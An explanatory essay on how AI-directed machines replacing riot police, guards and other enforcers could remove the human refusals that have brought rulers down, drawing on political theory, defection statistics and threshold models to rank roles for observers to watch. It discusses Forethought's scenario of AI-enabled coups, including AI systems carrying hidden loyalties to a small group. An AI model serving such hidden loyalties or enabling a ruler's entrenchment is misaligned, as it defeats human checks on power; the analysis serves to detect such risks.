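# Automation of the enforcement roles whose refusal could still bring down a ruler, and how to detect it

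## Why rulers need people who can refuse orders

An enforcement role is a job that involves applying or threatening force for the state, such as that of a riot officer, border guard, prison guard, palace sentry or member of a nuclear weapons crew. States have always had to fill these jobs with people, and people sometimes refuse orders. Soldiers decline to fire on a crowd, police officers go home, and bodyguards turn on the man they guard. AI-directed machines could take over part of this work, and several writers argue that a ruler who no longer needed people to do it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to remove.

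Defection is any failure of security forces to carry out orders against the ruler's opponents, from standing idle or deserting to changing sides. The power to refuse is a person's practical ability to stop or delay an act of force by not doing their part. Soldiers can have this power even when none of them is defecting, and a ruler who suspects that they have it will be careful about what he orders. *Nonviolence versus capitalism* describes an example from El Salvador in 1944. The military regime of Maximiliano Hernández Martínez easily put down an army revolt. Then students went on strike, physicians and business people joined them until the country came to a standstill, police shot a boy dead, and crowds filled the streets. In this account, Martínez did not send troops against the crowds because the soldiers might refuse, although they had just proved reliable against rebels in uniform.

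### The old claim: force depends on cooperation

The French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie wrote the classic statement of the idea that rulers depend on their subjects. Liberty Fund's *Étienne de la Boétie, “The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude”* dates the manuscript to about 1552–53 and says its radical content kept it out of print while he lived. In *Anti-Dictator*, Harry Kurz's English translation, La Boétie argues that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he has to use his subjects' eyes to spy on everyone and their arms to beat them. People can therefore bring him down without attacking him if they stop supporting him, and La Boétie compares his fall to that of a colossus that has lost its pedestal.

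La Boétie did not think tyranny was as fragile as that passage, taken alone, suggests. Later in the essay he describes what he calls the mainspring of domination. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under the six hundred run provinces and finances. Beyond them, a hundred thousand people, even millions, are tied to the ruler through the same chain. On this account, the ruler buys cooperation layer by layer. La Boétie thinks armed guards are mostly for show, and says that Roman emperors were killed by their own archers more often than they were saved by them. This is a problem for anyone who worries only about armed robots, because a ruler who replaces the archers still has to keep the six hundred happy.

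Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume applied this idea to soldiers. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argues that force is always on the side of the governed because there are more of them, so governors have only opinion to support them. An Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his mamluks (slave soldiers) or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". Even rule by fear depends on such support, Hume argues, because a tyrant can personally hurt only the few people within reach. Anyone who fears him really fears what other people will do on his behalf, and those people must have some reason of their own for doing it.

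The modern version comes from Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance. *From Dictatorship to Democracy* lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, psychological and ideological habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions, meaning punishments for the disobedient. All six depend on cooperation. Even sanctions, which a ruler uses on people who have stopped cooperating, need people to administer them. In *The Technique of Nonviolent Action*, Sharp therefore groups the army and police with the transport system and the bureaucracy, as things that work only while other people help. He argues in *Social Power and Political Freedom* that when a ruler's paid "helpers" and agents withdraw, the ruler weakens roughly in proportion.

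*Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review by the social scientist Brian Martin, reports Sharp's view that a ruler's helpers obey for several reasons, including habit, fear of punishment, moral obligation and self-interest. Each of these can weaken. A conscript may come to fear the crowd more than his officers, or decide that the regime will soon fall and he will lose his pension.

Sharp supports the theory with examples of regimes that fell quickly. The communist governments of East Germany and Czechoslovakia fell within weeks in 1989, as did Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986, and the Shah of Iran fell within months despite his military strength. These cases show that well-armed governments can collapse quickly, but because Sharp chose cases where resistance won, they can't show how often this happens or how much the security forces contributed to each collapse. Counts of defection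 across many uprisings are better evidence on that.

In Sharp's theory, a ruler depends on the whole society, including clerks and railway workers. A narrower concept, the human chokepoint, is more useful for judging the effect of machines. A human chokepoint is an enforcement role that a ruler cannot do without and whose holders have the power to refuse. A ceremonial guard's role is not a chokepoint if he can walk off the job without endangering anyone's rule. An indispensable technician's role also falls short if she learns of a particular act of force only afterwards, because she then has no practical way to stop it.

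### Arendt's exception

The political theorist Hannah Arendt accepted most of this, but named a condition under which it would stop being true. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) distinguishes power, which belongs to people acting together and always needs numbers, from violence, which needs implements and can, up to a point, manage without numbers. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, she writes, so improvements in weaponry hardly affect the odds of revolution. The odds depend on whether soldiers and police will use the weapons. Once they refuse, the weapons themselves change hands, as they did within a few hours in the Hungarian Revolution of 1956.

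Her other example is from France, where President de Gaulle left Paris during the student revolt of May 1968 to see General Massu and other commanders. Arendt reads the trip as a request for support, for which he had to make concessions in return, including an amnesty for General Salan. He would not have needed to go if commands had been enough. She concedes that not much was known about the negotiations, so this is interpretation, but it does show that people at a chokepoint can bargain with the ruler who depends on them.

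Sharp describes a ruler weakening in proportion to the help he loses. If so, automating half of a security force would remove about half of the danger that its members pose to him. Arendt instead describes a sudden breakdown after which weapons are useless. That would imply a threshold, so automation might make little difference for years and then a great deal.

Arendt writes that no government has ever rested on violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and their informers. In her view, only robot soldiers could change this. They would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. She repeated the passage almost word for word in her book *On Violence* (1970).

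Arendt's exception applies only if robots replace human soldiers *completely*, and she described no actual machine. In her notes, she traces the idea to an essay by M. W. Thring, published in a 1968 collection on future weapons. The essay predicted that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", but more than half a century later armies still consist mostly of people. The failed prediction does not affect the logic of the exception, but it is a reason to assess that logic separately from forecasts of when robots will replace soldiers.

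In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), written when American drone strikes were a live issue, Roger Berkowitz grants that no tyrant is fully autonomous, since drones need people to build, program and maintain them. But he argues that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than people whose job is to arrest and kill dissenters. The ruler would then still depend on other people, but on ones less likely to refuse. This is a plausible guess about psychology, but Berkowitz offers no data to support it.

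### The argument restated for AI

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar turned Arendt's sentence into a detailed scenario. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts where La Boétie did: even dictators rely on others. Soldiers, civil servants and workers each hold a little of the ruler's power, and their reluctance to follow unlawful or unethical orders has been a crucial check throughout history. Anyone who wants to stage a military coup today has to win over human soldiers. The report's main claim is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this need, because leaders could fill the same posts with systems loyal to one person or a small group. (Hidden loyalties, which a developer might build into a system without its owner's knowledge, are a further danger in the report.)

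The distinction between replacement and assistance is central here. A change counts as replacement if the task then gets done without the people who could have refused it, and as assistance if those people remain in place. Giving a riot squad better cameras is assistance, because the officers can still refuse to get off the bus.

Forethought argues that a modest automated force might be enough for a coup, even if the rest of the army remained human, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. This is a much weaker condition than Arendt's. After the coup, AI workers could blunt strikes and civil disobedience, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him, so he might stay in power indefinitely. Forethought states that all this depends on AI far more capable than anything available when the report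 was published. The systems would have to surpass top human experts and control robots that could fully replace soldiers. Forethought considers it plausible that such systems will arrive within five or ten years, but notes broad disagreement.

The other main version of the argument does not require a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens tolerably well largely because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and that AI could gradually reduce this need without anyone plotting it. The paper's closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and so can listen less to taxpayers. The parallel is only partial, because rentier governments still need soldiers and spend some of that income on keeping the military loyal.

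Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that security forces restrain a government. The forces might overthrow it, or stand by while others do, if it antagonizes them too much or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organizations or individually. Automation can remove one restraint and leave the other. If a state automates its riot police but not its army, no riot officer can refuse to charge a crowd, but the generals can still decide that the government has gone too far. Kulveit and colleagues see revolution as the population's last resort, and think AI surveillance might prevent it by predicting unrest and shutting it down early.

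They expect states to adopt these systems for ordinary reasons: to compete with other states, to save money, and to have officials who build no power base of their own. A government could therefore lose the restraints on its power without meaning to, and looking for sinister motives would not reveal the loss.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took up this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Mike Magee, writing on The Health Care Blog, quotes its central point, that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei particularly worries about too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. His critics, including the AI researcher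 Yann LeCun, accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to get regulation that suits it.

These writers are all concerned with rulers who become harder to remove, but some of their claims are stronger than others. Entrenchment is the process by which a ruler or regime becomes steadily harder to remove, and it becomes irreversible when no realistic way to remove them remains. Many rulers have entrenched themselves and still fallen. Forethought means irreversibility when it writes of a ruler who might stay indefinitely, as do Kulveit and colleagues when they write of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

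### The argument in five steps

1. Rule needs enforcement. A ruler with determined opponents must have someone or something to apply force to them.
2. Enforcers can refuse. As long as people do the work, some of them have the power to stop or delay it.
3. Refusal has been a last way out. When elections, courts and negotiation have failed or never existed, defection has sometimes brought a ruler down.
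4. Machines do not refuse. A state that can hand the work to them gets the force without the risk.
5. So when a state replaces the last people who could have refused, that is a sign that the way out is closing.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about the past, and historians can check them case by case. They can also count how often defection has decided the outcome, and in which jobs.

Step 4 combines a fact with two forecasts. Forethought found in 2025 that military AI was designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for whether an order was legal. The first forecast is that machines will become good enough to do the enforcers' work without them. The second is that the machines will keep obeying, which depends on what their makers and buyers decide. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI that robustly refuses unlawful orders. More tentatively, they suggest a hard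 rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, so that only a human army could put down an uprising. If a state adopted such rules and could not secretly disable them, its machines would sometimes refuse orders.

Step 5 is also a forecast, inferred from the other four steps. A sign is an observable fact, such as a purchase or a rule change, that makes replacement or entrenchment more or less likely. A good sign can still mislead in a given country, and whether the conclusion follows from the other steps is a separate question. The word "last" also matters a great deal. A government that automates its border posts but still needs human riot police has removed one chokepoint and kept another. Which one matters more depends on how people in those jobs have affected rulers in the past.

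## Deciding which enforcement roles to watch

No one can watch every job in a country's security services, and most of those jobs matter little to whether the ruler survives. Past uprisings are the best guide to which ones matter. It is fairly clear from them that rulers tend to fall when their security forces refuse orders, but much less clear that the refusal causes their fall. The statistics also don't separate riot officers from border guards or prison staff, so any ranking of roles has to rest partly on reasoning about how refusal starts and spreads.

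### Defection in 323 campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to end a regime, drive out a foreign occupier or secede. They took the violent cases mainly from existing war data and the nonviolent ones from the literature on protest movements, then asked specialists what was missing. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

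They also recorded whether the security forces defected during each campaign. They counted only large-scale, systematic breakdowns in carrying out the regime's orders, so a dozen deserters or one idle platoon would not qualify. They then used multinomial logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the ratio of successes to failures when the other factors stayed the same. Defection multiplied that ratio by about 4.4 among 234 campaigns that met violent repression, and by about 46 among 94 nonviolent campaigns. For violent campaigns the estimate was about 2, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

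Stephan and Chenoweth describe nonviolent campaigns with defections as forty-six times more likely to succeed, but that figure multiplies the odds of success, not the probability. Suppose that without defections one campaign succeeds for every four that fail, leaving partial successes aside. With defections, 46 would succeed for every four that fail. The chance of success would rise from 20 percent to 92 percent, a large increase but less than fivefold. The exact size of the effect is unreliable because the model fits nine variables to only 94 campaigns, and coding a handful of cases differently could change it substantially.

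Large-scale defections were recorded in only about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians or officials may shift their loyalty when soldiers don't, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. Enforcement machines that never refused orders would therefore block one way of removing a ruler, but others would remain.

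Some of those wins may have involved a refusal that nobody could record. During Chile's mass protests in 2019, the president made statements implying that he would order the army to repress them, and military leaders responded by making clear what the army would and would not do. The officers had used their power to refuse, but no one openly disobeyed an order, so a researcher counting breakdowns in obedience might miss this case.

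The list of campaigns also leaves out movements that never grew into campaigns because obedient police crushed them early, as Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge. This omission inflates the 53 percent success rate for nonviolent campaigns, but it probably makes defection look less important than it was, because the missing cases are mostly failures in which the forces obeyed. The 53 percent is also an average over a century. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, an article introducing a newer version of the data, reports that the success rate has declined since 2001.

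### What refusal usually looks like

Stephan and Chenoweth expected soldiers to defect more often when the opposition was unarmed, but found no significant difference. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, concluded instead that nonviolent tactics are much more likely to lead to defection. They counted shirking, or standing idle, as defection.

Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that results conflict partly because researchers have lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. An officer deciding whether to refuse weighs how bad it would be to repress people, to fight or to get out, and an unarmed crowd affects this differently from a rebel army. The three researchers found that nonviolent campaigns make only some kinds of large-scale loyalty shift more likely. Security forces more often shirk, speak up for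 the opposition or against the regime, and withdraw their support. Desertion and side-switching are more common when the campaign is violent. That makes sense, since a soldier under fire has a reason to run, and in a civil war there may be another army to join.

So the refusal that unarmed opponents can hope for is mostly inaction. An officer arrives late, fires high or stays in the bus. Replacing the officer is an unusually good remedy for a ruler facing this kind of refusal. To stop soldiers from deserting to a rebel army, a state has to guard them, pay them or frighten them, but it can end shirking by giving the task to a machine.

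An observer who watches only for mutinies and desertions will miss most disloyalty, which takes quieter forms. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that should make these forms easier to study, although the data end before the uprisings of the past decade.

### Does refusal bring the ruler down?

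One objection to all these figures is that soldiers may abandon a ruler because he is already falling. *A long walk to freedom* (Williamson, 2018), a master's thesis, explains why they would. A soldier loses his job and may become a target if he defects and the regime survives, but he may face a trial or a purge if he stays loyal and it falls. Each soldier therefore has a strong interest in guessing which side will win and joining it in time. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) reviews several studies that likewise conclude that the risk of defection surges once the forces recognize that they are on the losing side.

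The data from 1900 to 2006 cannot rule this out. Stephan and Chenoweth counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so they treated an army that changed sides on the last day the same as one that refused in the first week. They state that their design cannot establish causality because it leaves out the order of events.

Stephan and Chenoweth's estimate for defection may also include part of the effect of crowd size, because their regressions did not include the size of the campaign. Neu (2018), writing for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, notes that military defection becomes more likely as more people take part in a campaign. But a huge crowd can also hurt a ruler without involving soldiers, by stopping work and emptying the treasury.

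Researchers sometimes deal with such problems by using an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome only through that cause, so it works a little like a coin toss in an experiment. Williamson used one to study 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006. His instrument was the country's fertility rate, which was supposed to influence whether campaigns chose nonviolent or violent methods. He concluded that nonviolence raises the chance of success, but that the advantage fades over the years.

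There are two reasons not to rely on this as evidence about refusal. Fertility is correlated with education and the age of the population, which could affect a ruler's survival in other ways. More importantly, the instrument is for nonviolence. Williamson tests defection only with an ordinary regression, in which it strongly predicts success. A better test would need an event that made soldiers refuse in some countries but not in others while leaving the rulers equally strong. Measures against coups won't work as an instrument, even though Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found more defection where rulers had used many of them, because dividing an army and promoting by loyalty also make it worse at its job.

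Williamson's timing data are more informative. Security forces defected in 47 percent of the nonviolent campaigns. Among the longer campaigns that saw no defection in their first year, only 22 percent saw one later. Williamson's explanation is that each time a unit obeys, the others become surer that it will obey again. The pattern could also be a selection effect, since regimes with unusually loyal forces are more likely to survive the first year. Either way, a ruler whose forces stay loyal through the first year is much safer afterwards.

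Replacing soldiers with machines can matter even if soldiers only follow the side they expect to win. Soldiers estimate a regime's chances largely from what they expect other soldiers to do, which is why, on Williamson's account, even a few early deserters can set off many more. The expectation of collapse and the refusals then reinforce each other, and no separate event decides the outcome first. If machines do the work, there are far fewer people whose behavior anyone needs to guess, so these expectations cannot set off a cascade of refusals. Replacing soldiers would make little difference if something else decided the outcome, such as an empty treasury or the loss of a foreign protector. Machines might delay a ruler's fall in that case, but they would not solve the underlying problem.

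We can't tell from the evidence how many past collapses were self-fulfilling in this way. Gates and colleagues report that brutal repression and widespread defection both tend to end a nonviolent campaign quickly, repression in failure and defection in success. This pattern comes from observational data, but it fits the idea that what the forces do early on often matters, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only confirm an outcome already decided.

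### Three uprisings and the units that decided them

In the summer of 2024, student protests in Bangladesh over quotas for government jobs grew into a movement to remove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Police and paramilitary units killed hundreds of people, but the protests continued. Hasina then depended on the army to enforce a curfew. On the night of 4 August, the army's senior officers decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce it, and she fled to India the next day.

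In 2025, young people in Madagascar began protesting against water and power cuts. Police and gendarmes used force against them for about two weeks. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army corps that mainly handles personnel and administration, called on the security forces to refuse orders to shoot and joined the protesters in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina left the country within days, and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power. CAPSAT had also helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

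Bahrain's security forces stayed loyal to the monarchy in 2011, and the protest movement lost. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* (Chenoweth, Hocking and Marks, 2022) puts participation at up to 7 percent of the population, which is very high. Mongolia's democracy movement of 1989–1990 won with less than 1 percent. Bahrain's monarchy had recruited its forces mostly from the Sunni minority and partly from abroad, while most of the protesters were Shia. In March, troops and police from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates entered the country to support the monarchy, so the king had other forces to call on even if some Bahraini units had wavered.

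In Dhaka and Antananarivo, the refusal that decided the outcome came from soldiers, not riot police. The riot police mostly followed orders but failed to clear the streets, so each ruler needed the soldiers. In Egypt in 2011, the army similarly refused to back Hosni Mubarak against the uprising. In Tunisia the same winter, the army would do little more than protect infrastructure.

If Hasina's police had had enough machines to clear the streets by themselves, the generals could still have refused to help, but nobody would have asked them. Automating the front line can therefore make a refusal further back irrelevant without touching the people who might have refused. This works only if the machines are enough, because a ruler who still has to send for the army still depends on its willingness to obey.

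Refusal by soldiers also carries risks for protesters. Sean Paul Ashley of the University of Maryland examined nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013 and found that where security forces had defected, coups and civil wars were more likely afterwards and the new regimes were less democratic. Soldiers who have unseated one government have the experience and weapons to unseat another. In Madagascar, a colonel took power. In Egypt, the army that had let Mubarak fall removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* uses the Egyptian case to warn protest movements against colluding with security forces, and recommends seeking shifts within several elite groups instead.

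Ashley's result concerns what happens after a ruler falls, not whether he can fall, so it does not weaken the case for watching enforcement roles. But it means that a new democracy might have a legitimate reason to want fewer soldiers who can bring down governments.

### One hundred officers

In Madagascar, a single corps moved and much of the rest followed within days. A simple model in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain how this can happen. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. A riot officer who refuses alone may go to prison, but probably won't if sixty colleagues refuse too.

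Suppose 100 officers each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many refusals they must see before they refuse too. The officer with threshold 0 refuses whatever anyone else does. The officer with threshold 1 has then seen one refusal, so she refuses as well. That makes two, which is enough for the officer with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have refused.

If the ruler replaces the officer with threshold 1 with a machine that never refuses, the first officer still refuses. But the officer next most willing to refuse has a threshold of 2 and has seen only one refusal, so he obeys, as does everyone with a higher threshold. Replacing that one officer cuts the number of refusals from 100 to 1. If the ruler instead replaces the ten officers with the highest thresholds, the other ninety still refuse.

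By the same reasoning, the number of officers in this line who refuse always equals the lowest threshold among those replaced, because the chain breaks there.

| Officers replaced by machines | Officers who still refuse |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The ten with the highest thresholds (90 to 99) | 90 |
| One at random | About 50 on average |
| Ten at random | About 8 on average |
| The one with threshold 1 | 1 |
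| The one with threshold 0 | 0 |

Replacing ten members of a hundred-person force with machines could leave ninety people whose refusal still matters, or none, depending on which roles the machines fill. An observer who reports only that the force is "10 percent automated" leaves out the most important fact, which is what those roles are.

Real forces are not so neatly arranged, and the result above depends heavily on that neatness. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) works out what happens when one person starts and everyone else's threshold is random, with each value equally likely. In a large group of N people, the average share who end up joining is about √(π/2N), or roughly 12 in 100 for 100 officers and 4 in 100 for 1,000. For a group of 100, the paper's formula also gives about a 37 percent chance that nobody follows the first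 officer and only a 1 percent chance that all 100 refuse. Random thresholds usually leave a gap near the low end, and the chain of refusals stops there even if no machine has replaced an officer.

Most forces are therefore less prone to sudden collapse than the perfect ladder suggests, so a machine will often stop a chain of refusals that would have stopped anyway. But a force can also have several officers at each of the lower thresholds. If there are two officers at every threshold from 0 to 49 and a machine replaces one of those with threshold 1, all 99 remaining officers still refuse. Where many officers are nearly ready to refuse, a ruler would have to replace a good number of them to make a difference.

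A staff list doesn't show officers' thresholds, and officers may not know their own in advance, but an observer can make reasonable guesses. Officers who come from the city where the protests are, or who have relatives in the crowd, are likely to have lower thresholds than men brought in from a distant province. Chenoweth and colleagues compared protest strategies in a computer simulation and found that small and medium-sized movements did best when activists concentrated on the least loyal of the ruler's supporters. A ruler who sent machines first to the units he trusted least would be using the same strategy to protect himself. That pattern deserves more attention than a larger purchase of machines spread evenly across the force.

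Machines might also change the thresholds of the people who remain. If the line will advance whether or not an officer joins it, refusing is as dangerous for her as before but achieves less, so she could wait for more colleagues to refuse first. Granovetter's model does not cover this effect, and standing beside a machine that shoots people could conceivably make some officers more willing to refuse.

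### Five criteria for ranking roles

The first thing to check is **whether rule fails without the role**, because a role the ruler can do without is not a human chokepoint, however many of its holders refuse. The answer can differ between ordinary times and a crisis. Many rulers could manage without riot police in a quiet month, but very few could with half a million people outside a ministry.

**How many people must comply.** If a task needs fifty people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, all of them will comply only about 8 percent of the time. With two people, the figure is 90 percent. Most real tasks can tolerate some refusals (a riot line can advance with a few gaps), and people influence each other, so their chances of refusing are not independent. Even so, tasks that need more people are generally more vulnerable to refusal, and a ruler can hand-pick two loyal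 people but not ten thousand. A small crew is also cheaper to replace with machines, and the change may appear in only one contract.

**Contact with the public.** In the simulation by Chenoweth and colleagues, a police officer defects once protesters make up a large enough share of the people nearby. Strategies that brought activists closer to the ruler's supporters did better than mass mobilization alone. The team checked the model against all 110 nonviolent attempts to overthrow a government between 1945 and 2014. But the model assumes that closeness causes defection rather than showing it, and it leaves out whatever a regime might do to prevent defections. The best reason to take contact seriously is that an officer who can see that the people in front of him are unarmed, and that one of them is his neighbor, has information that could change his mind.

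**How fast others can step in.** A refusal matters only while the ruler has no one else to send. Bahrain's king, for example, had foreign troops a short drive away. Whether replacements would arrive soon enough depends on how long the ruler can wait, which might be an hour at a palace gate and several months at a prison.

One factor in deciding which roles to watch is whether other units can see a refusal. In the threshold model, officers respond only to refusals they know about. If a guard in a closed prison quietly declines to beat someone, guards at other prisons won't hear of it, so his refusal won't spread to them. But when soldiers embrace protesters in a main square, video of it can reach barracks across the country by evening.

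These factors shouldn't be combined into a single score. Indispensability and the lack of substitutes determine how much a refusal would hurt the ruler, while numbers, contact and visibility affect how likely a refusal is to start and spread. A role is worth watching only if a refusal could both hurt the ruler and plausibly happen, so a high mark for contact can't make up for the ruler not needing the job done.

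| Role | Does rule fail without it? | How many must comply? | Contact with the public | How fast can others step in? | Can other units see a refusal? | Priority for judging entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot control | Often, once crowds are large | Hundreds to thousands | High, face to face | Hours to days, usually from the army | Yes, almost at once | Highest |
| Palace security | Yes, during a coup or an attack on the palace | Dozens to hundreds, often hand-picked | Low | Often too slowly, as minutes can decide | Partly; the result soon becomes known | High |
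| Border and exit control | Only if the ruler needs to keep people in | Many, spread over many posts | Fairly high, often one traveler at a time | Quickly at one post, slowly along a whole border | Yes, if people start to pour through | High in closed countries, low elsewhere |
| Prisons and detention | Seldom at once; long campaigns of mass arrest depend on it | Many, working in shifts | Low with the public, constant with prisoners | Hours to days, from police or soldiers | Rarely | Medium |
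| Nuclear custody and launch | Rarely, because the weapons are little use against a crowd | Few | Almost none | Depends on procedures that states keep secret | Almost never | Low, though the danger to the world is great |

The entries are judgments, and some are less certain than others. Riot control ranks first because the data on nonviolent campaigns are largely about people in this position, and officers in the street have the contact and the audience that allow refusal to spread. The main doubt is that riot police often obey. In a country whose police have always fired when ordered to, replacing them may remove very little power to refuse, and the important effect may be that the ruler never has to call in the army.

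Palace guards are hard to rank among the roles to watch. There are few of them, and their refusal can bring down a ruler within hours. But rulers choose them for loyalty and often keep them separate from the rest of the forces, so they may be the last to refuse. When they do, another strongman may take power. Replacing them with machines would make a ruler safer from his own circle, but not from a general strike.

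Whether border guards are worth watching depends almost entirely on the country. A government that survives by preventing its people from leaving badly needs its guards to obey. Other rulers are glad to see their opponents go, and lose nothing important if guards let them out. An observer should determine which kind of government is in power before counting cameras or sensors at the border.

Prison staff might belong higher in the table. A ruler who has arrested ten thousand opponents needs staff to hold them, and the arrests would achieve little if the staff refused. But prison guards did not decide the outcome of any uprising described above. That could be because their refusal rarely matters, or only because few people outside the prisons learn of it.

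Nuclear crews score low because rulers don't use nuclear missiles to control their own capitals. One person who refuses to launch might save millions of lives, so automating the launch would still be alarming, but mainly for reasons other than its effect on a ruler's hold on power. A possible exception is a ruler whose control of the arsenal protects him from foreign intervention or gives him leverage over rival generals.

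The regular army is not one of the five roles, although it decided the outcome in Bangladesh and Madagascar. An observer who followed only the police budget in either country would have missed the soldiers. It makes sense to classify people by task rather than by uniform, so a soldier enforcing a curfew counts as riot control and a soldier at a frontier post counts as a border guard.

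## Checking whether a machine removes the power to refuse

A ruler who buys riot drones may still need people to fly them, charge them, keep their radio link working and sell him spare parts, and any of them might refuse. To find out how much power to refuse is left, an observer can follow one order from the person who gives it to the person it hurts and ask at each step who could stop it. The same method works for drones, sentry guns, missiles and prison locks.

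1. Pick one concrete act of force, such as clearing the square outside parliament on Friday evening. "Riot control" is too vague to trace.
2. Write down everything that has to happen between the order and its effect. Include work that someone does days or months earlier, such as charging batteries or renewing a software license.
3. Name the people who do each of these things. The list will usually include a commander, an operator, a technician, a network engineer and a supplier.
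4. Ask whether each person knows what they are doing, whether they can stop it in time, and how quickly the ruler could replace them.

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the person cannot refuse this particular act. A technician who charges the drones' batteries every morning without ever hearing where they will fly can resign, but she can't refuse a specific flight. A network engineer may know exactly what is happening and still be unable to prevent it, if the drone can continue on its own after losing its link. The question about replacement is about how long a refusal would delay the act. If a colleague takes over four minutes after a pilot walks out, the delay is four minutes.

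Distant suppliers are the easiest to miss. In 2026 the Pentagon told its contractors to find and remove everything made by the AI company Anthropic. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies subcontract to one another so much that users may not know whose AI an application relies on. An outsider tracing the suppliers of a foreign police force's drones will know even less, so the list should have a line for unidentified suppliers.

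### Steering, watching and neither

A remote-controlled machine does nothing unless a person directs each action. Its pilot can therefore refuse by inaction, which is how security forces most often refuse when they face unarmed crowds. She can fly slowly, report a camera fault or aim badly.

A person watches a supervised machine and can stop it, but if she does nothing, it goes ahead. To refuse, she has to intervene within a few seconds, and the system may well record that she did, which makes quiet shirking almost impossible. She may also be watching several machines at once. If she has twenty, and each decides once a minute whether to fire, she has three seconds for each decision. She could still halt the whole operation, but she could hardly judge individual shots.

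An autonomous machine acts without a human operator, so the last person who can refuse is whoever sends it out, and that person has to decide before seeing what it will do. If the ruler can send it out himself, only the people who prepare it can refuse, and they may not know what it will be used for.

A machine's behavior when its operator does nothing, or when it loses contact, is better evidence of its grade than a brochure's promise of "human control". That behavior can also change quickly, because a software update could turn a remote-controlled drone into a supervised one without changing anything visible from outside.

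### Sixty officers and a crew of six

Suppose a city has sixty riot officers, one of whom commands the others. The government replaces them with remote-controlled drones that drop tear gas. The new system needs two pilots, a commander, three technicians and the company that makes the drones.

| Who | Do they know what they are doing? | Can they stop it in time? | How fast could the ruler replace them? |
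|---|---|---|---|
| Before: sixty officers | Yes, they can see the crowd | Yes, by standing still | Hours, if another unit is nearby |
| After: two pilots | Yes, through a camera | Yes, by not steering | Minutes with a reserve pilot, otherwise days or weeks |
| After: commander | Yes | Yes, by not giving the order | Minutes, by promoting a deputy |
| After: three technicians | Only if someone tells them | Only before takeoff | Days or weeks |
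| After: supplier | Seldom | No, unless the drones need its servers to fly | Months |

Sixty people could refuse before the change, but only the two pilots and the commander can afterwards. The three technicians could also refuse if they knew what the flight was for, which would bring the total to six, but the government can prevent that by not telling them.

Each of the three matters far more than any one of the sixty did. If each of the sixty officers independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing to gas a peaceful crowd, and the line can't advance when fifteen or more hang back, the operation fails about 21 percent of the time. If three of the same officers work in the control room instead, and the drones can't operate unless all three cooperate, it fails about 49 percent of the time. Shrinking the force and changing nothing else would therefore more than double the chance that refusals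 stop the operation.

But a government can vet a crew this small. It can pick men who owe it their careers, check their relatives and pay them well. If vetting lowers each member's chance of refusing to 2 percent, the operation fails only about 6 percent of the time. The two forces would be equally reliable if each crew member had about a 7 percent chance of refusing. So the small crew is safer for the ruler only because he can select it, and an observer should try to learn who selected it.

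These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions about the officers. If each had a 10 percent chance of refusing and they still decided independently, fifteen would refuse in fewer than one in a thousand operations, and the vetted crew would be less reliable than the officers. However, officers standing in the same street don't decide independently. Their 10 percent could be an average, with about 60 percent refusing on one terrible day in ten and about 4 percent on the other nine. The line would then break on roughly one day in ten, most likely when the whole city had turned against the government. A crew picked for not sharing the city's mood, and working behind a closed door, is much less likely to refuse together on such a day.

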